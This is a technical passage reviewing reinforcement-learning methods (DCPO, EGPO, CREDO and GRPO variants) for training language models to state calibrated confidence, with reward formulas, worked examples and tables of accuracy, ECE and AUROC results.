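DCPO, like RLCR, asks for a number after the answer, but it rewards the two parts of the response separately. The reasoning and the answer get the usual correctness reward, while the confidence tokens get

$$R_i^{\text{conf}} = -\,\bigl|\,c_i - T_i\,\bigr|, \qquad T_i = \lambda \bar{Z} + (1-\lambda) Z_i$$

where $\bar{Z}$ is the share of right answers in the group and $\lambda$ is 0.5. GRPO turns each reward into its own advantage. A mask then applies the correctness advantage only to the reasoning tokens and the confidence advantage only to the confidence tokens. The two parts still share the network's weights, so the separation is not complete.

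The target works even when all the samples agree. Suppose eight responses give the same wrong answer. Six state a confidence of 0.95, one states 0.80 and one states 0.60. Agreement is 1, but the answer key sets $\bar{Z}$ and every target to zero. The reasoning tokens get no gradient, as in plain GRPO. The confidence tokens get advantages of −0.52 in each response that stated 0.95, +0.73 in the one that stated 0.80 and +2.41 in the one that stated 0.60, so training lowers the model's confidence on this question. If the shared answer were right, the targets would be 1 and the advantages would have the opposite signs.

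The information comes from the answer key, which is not available when someone uses the model. For the training to help with a new question, the model must have learned to recognise the kinds of problem it tends to get wrong. The method also needs some variation in the stated confidences. If all eight responses had stated a confidence of 0.95, their confidence advantages would all be zero.

The reward's use of absolute error is a weak point. Ma and colleagues prove that the best stated confidence equals the model's accuracy, but the proof requires a scoring rule that gives the best expected score for stating the true probability. With absolute error, the model scores best by stating the median target. Suppose two of eight responses are right and the model cannot tell which. The targets are 0.625 for the right responses and 0.125 for the others, so the model scores best by stating 0.125, although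 the true probability is 0.25. If the group's accuracy were the only target, the model would score best by stating 0.25.

In practice, the mixed target produced better calibration (ECE 0.128) than individual outcomes alone (0.138) or the group's accuracy alone (0.209). Individual outcomes can teach the model to distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same question, which the group's accuracy cannot. Combining the two rewards instead of separating them raised the ECE to 0.258 and lowered accuracy from 60.8 to 57.3 per cent.

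### Results for DCPO

The table gives the results on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy and ECE are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Confidence score | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Token probability | 49.0 | 0.311 | 0.750 |
| None | Stated | 46.4 | 0.435 | 0.674 |
| GRPO | Token probability | 60.4 | 0.248 | 0.736 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4 | 0.372 | 0.556 |
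| CCGSPG | Token probability | 57.6 | 0.230 | 0.833 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5 | 0.139 | 0.823 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8 | 0.128 | 0.914 |

Ma and colleagues highlight the fall in ECE from 0.435 to 0.128, but the first figure is for the untrained model. The fairer comparison is with GRPO's stated confidence, which has an ECE of 0.372. DCPO's advantage over RLCR is mainly in accuracy, since their calibration errors are almost equal. The same was true of Qwen3-14B, where DCPO averaged 64.5 per cent accuracy with an ECE of 0.135, and RLCR averaged 59.8 per cent with an ECE of 0.140.

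It is unclear how much accuracy RLCR loses. It scored 3.9 points below GRPO on the ordinary prompt, but only 0.9 points below when both had to state a confidence. GRPO had not trained with the confidence prompt, which may have lowered its score. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss with a different model and easier problems.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO itself can distort the probabilities a model states. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict partly random events, such as whether switching off a gene will strongly affect a cell. The model states a probability, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. All the predictions in a group are scored against the same outcome.

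Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8 and a group contains two predictions, 0.75 and 0.85. The prediction of 0.85 scores 0.125 higher than 0.75 if the event happens and 0.511 lower if it doesn't. Weighted by how often each case occurs, these differences nearly cancel ($0.8 \times 0.125 - 0.2 \times 0.511 = -0.002$), as they should for two predictions equally far from the truth. GRPO, however, divides by the group's standard deviation, so in both cases the better prediction gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one gets −1. The prediction of 0.85 then has an average advantage of $0.8 - 0.2 = +0.6$. A prediction of 0.99 would have the same average advantage when paired with 0.85, so training keeps pushing the stated probability towards certainty.

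| Algorithm | ECE, simulated events | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) compares each response with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec used Qwen3-4B for the gene experiments. All four algorithms were about equally accurate at picking the more likely outcome, so measuring accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Changing the clipping limit made almost no difference in the simulation.

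This bias does not explain why samples become more uniform when only correctness is rewarded. On a single mathematics question, all responses in a group share the same divisor, which changes the size of the update but not which responses it favours. The PPO run in Zhou and Li's Countdown experiments also lost variety, and it did not divide by the standard deviation. The finding is more relevant to training a model to state its confidence. DCPO divides its confidence rewards by their standard deviation, but each of its responses has its own outcome, so the size of any bias is unknown.

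### EGPO: uncertainty as a weight on the update

EGPO (Entropy-Guided Policy Optimization) does not train a confidence score at all. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Know What You Know*, instead use the model's uncertainty to decide how strongly each response should affect training. They compute the average negative log-probability per token, $\tilde{H}_i$, for each response and compare it with the group's average, $\bar{H}$. Apart from fixed upper and lower limits, the response's advantage is multiplied by

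$$w_i = \begin{cases} \max(1,\ \bar{H}/\tilde{H}_i) & \text{if the response is right} \\ \min(1,\ \bar{H}/\tilde{H}_i) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If the group's average is 0.2, a confident response at 0.1 gets a weight of 2 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. An uncertain response at 0.4 gets 1 if it is right and 0.5 if it is wrong. The method therefore reinforces confident successes most and penalizes uncertain failures least.

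When every response in a group is wrong, EGPO gives each one an advantage of −1 before weighting. Unlike GRPO, it therefore penalizes a wrong answer that the whole group shares, although the penalty doesn't indicate the right answer. Zhao and colleagues report consistent gains in reasoning performance. EGPO could raise or lower agreement. The penalty weakens unanimous mistakes, but the extra weight on right responses that are already likely should make entropy fall faster, by Cui and colleagues' account.

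### Clustered confidences and CREDO

Fan, Gao and colleagues found in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (September 2026) that the confidences models state in text cluster on a few values, and that right and wrong answers share these values. The clustering was present before training, and neither RLCR nor DCPO removed it. On programming problems, half of DCPO's responses had its highest confidence value, so no threshold could pick out a more reliable subset within that half.

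Fan and colleagues also tried to recover finer distinctions without retraining. When a model writes "0.9", it has assigned probabilities to the other digits too, and the probability-weighted average over all the digits gives a continuous score. The table compares the written and continuous scores in mathematics, using their own training runs on Qwen3-8B with three random seeds per method.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE, stated number | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, average over digits |
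|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 0.472 | 0.644 | 0.765 |
| GRPO | 70.6 | 0.199 | 0.775 | 0.864 |
| RLCR | 68.2 | 0.159 | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| DCPO | 72.2 | 0.217 | 0.848 | 0.858 |

When confidence was measured by the average over digits, GRPO did as well at ranking answers as the two methods that train confidence. The model still had usable information about its own errors after correctness training, but much of it was lost when the model gave its confidence as a single number.

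In these runs DCPO's calibration error was no lower than GRPO's, contrary to Ma and colleagues' result. The prompts may partly explain this. Fan and colleagues had the model list possible mistakes before giving its confidence, and Damani and colleagues found that such an analysis slightly improves calibration even in a model trained only for correctness. The runs also allowed much longer responses and used some different test sets.

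Fan and colleagues' own method, CREDO (Confidence REaDOut), replaces the written number with two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. If $z_H$ and $z_L$ are their logits, the confidence is

$$c = \frac{e^{z_H}}{e^{z_H} + e^{z_L}}$$

Because $c$ is computed directly from the logits, the trainer can differentiate it with respect to the weights and reduce the squared error by gradient descent. As in DCPO, the target mixes individual outcomes with the group's accuracy. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the group term biases the score towards the question's average. CREDO also gives more weight to answers whose outcome differs most from the stated confidence, such as confident mistakes and unexpected successes.

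With one seed, CREDO reached 75.3 per cent accuracy in mathematics, an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 71.5 per cent, 0.222 and 0.846 for DCPO. A simpler alternative, a small confidence predictor attached to a GRPO model, came close on calibration, with an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.902, so most of the improvement does not require changing how the model learns to answer. Ma and colleagues had concluded from the failure of their predictor that verifiable-reward training distorts a model's internal representation, but their predictor received only token probabilities, not the internal representation.

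These methods need only one response per question, while measuring agreement between samples requires many. The main comparisons don't include agreement between samples from the same trained models, so it remains unclear whether agreement or trained confidence would better identify wrong answers. If only the most confident half of the mathematics answers are kept, 98.6 per cent of CREDO's are correct, compared with 95.8 per cent for DCPO and 92.7 per cent for GRPO using its stated confidence.
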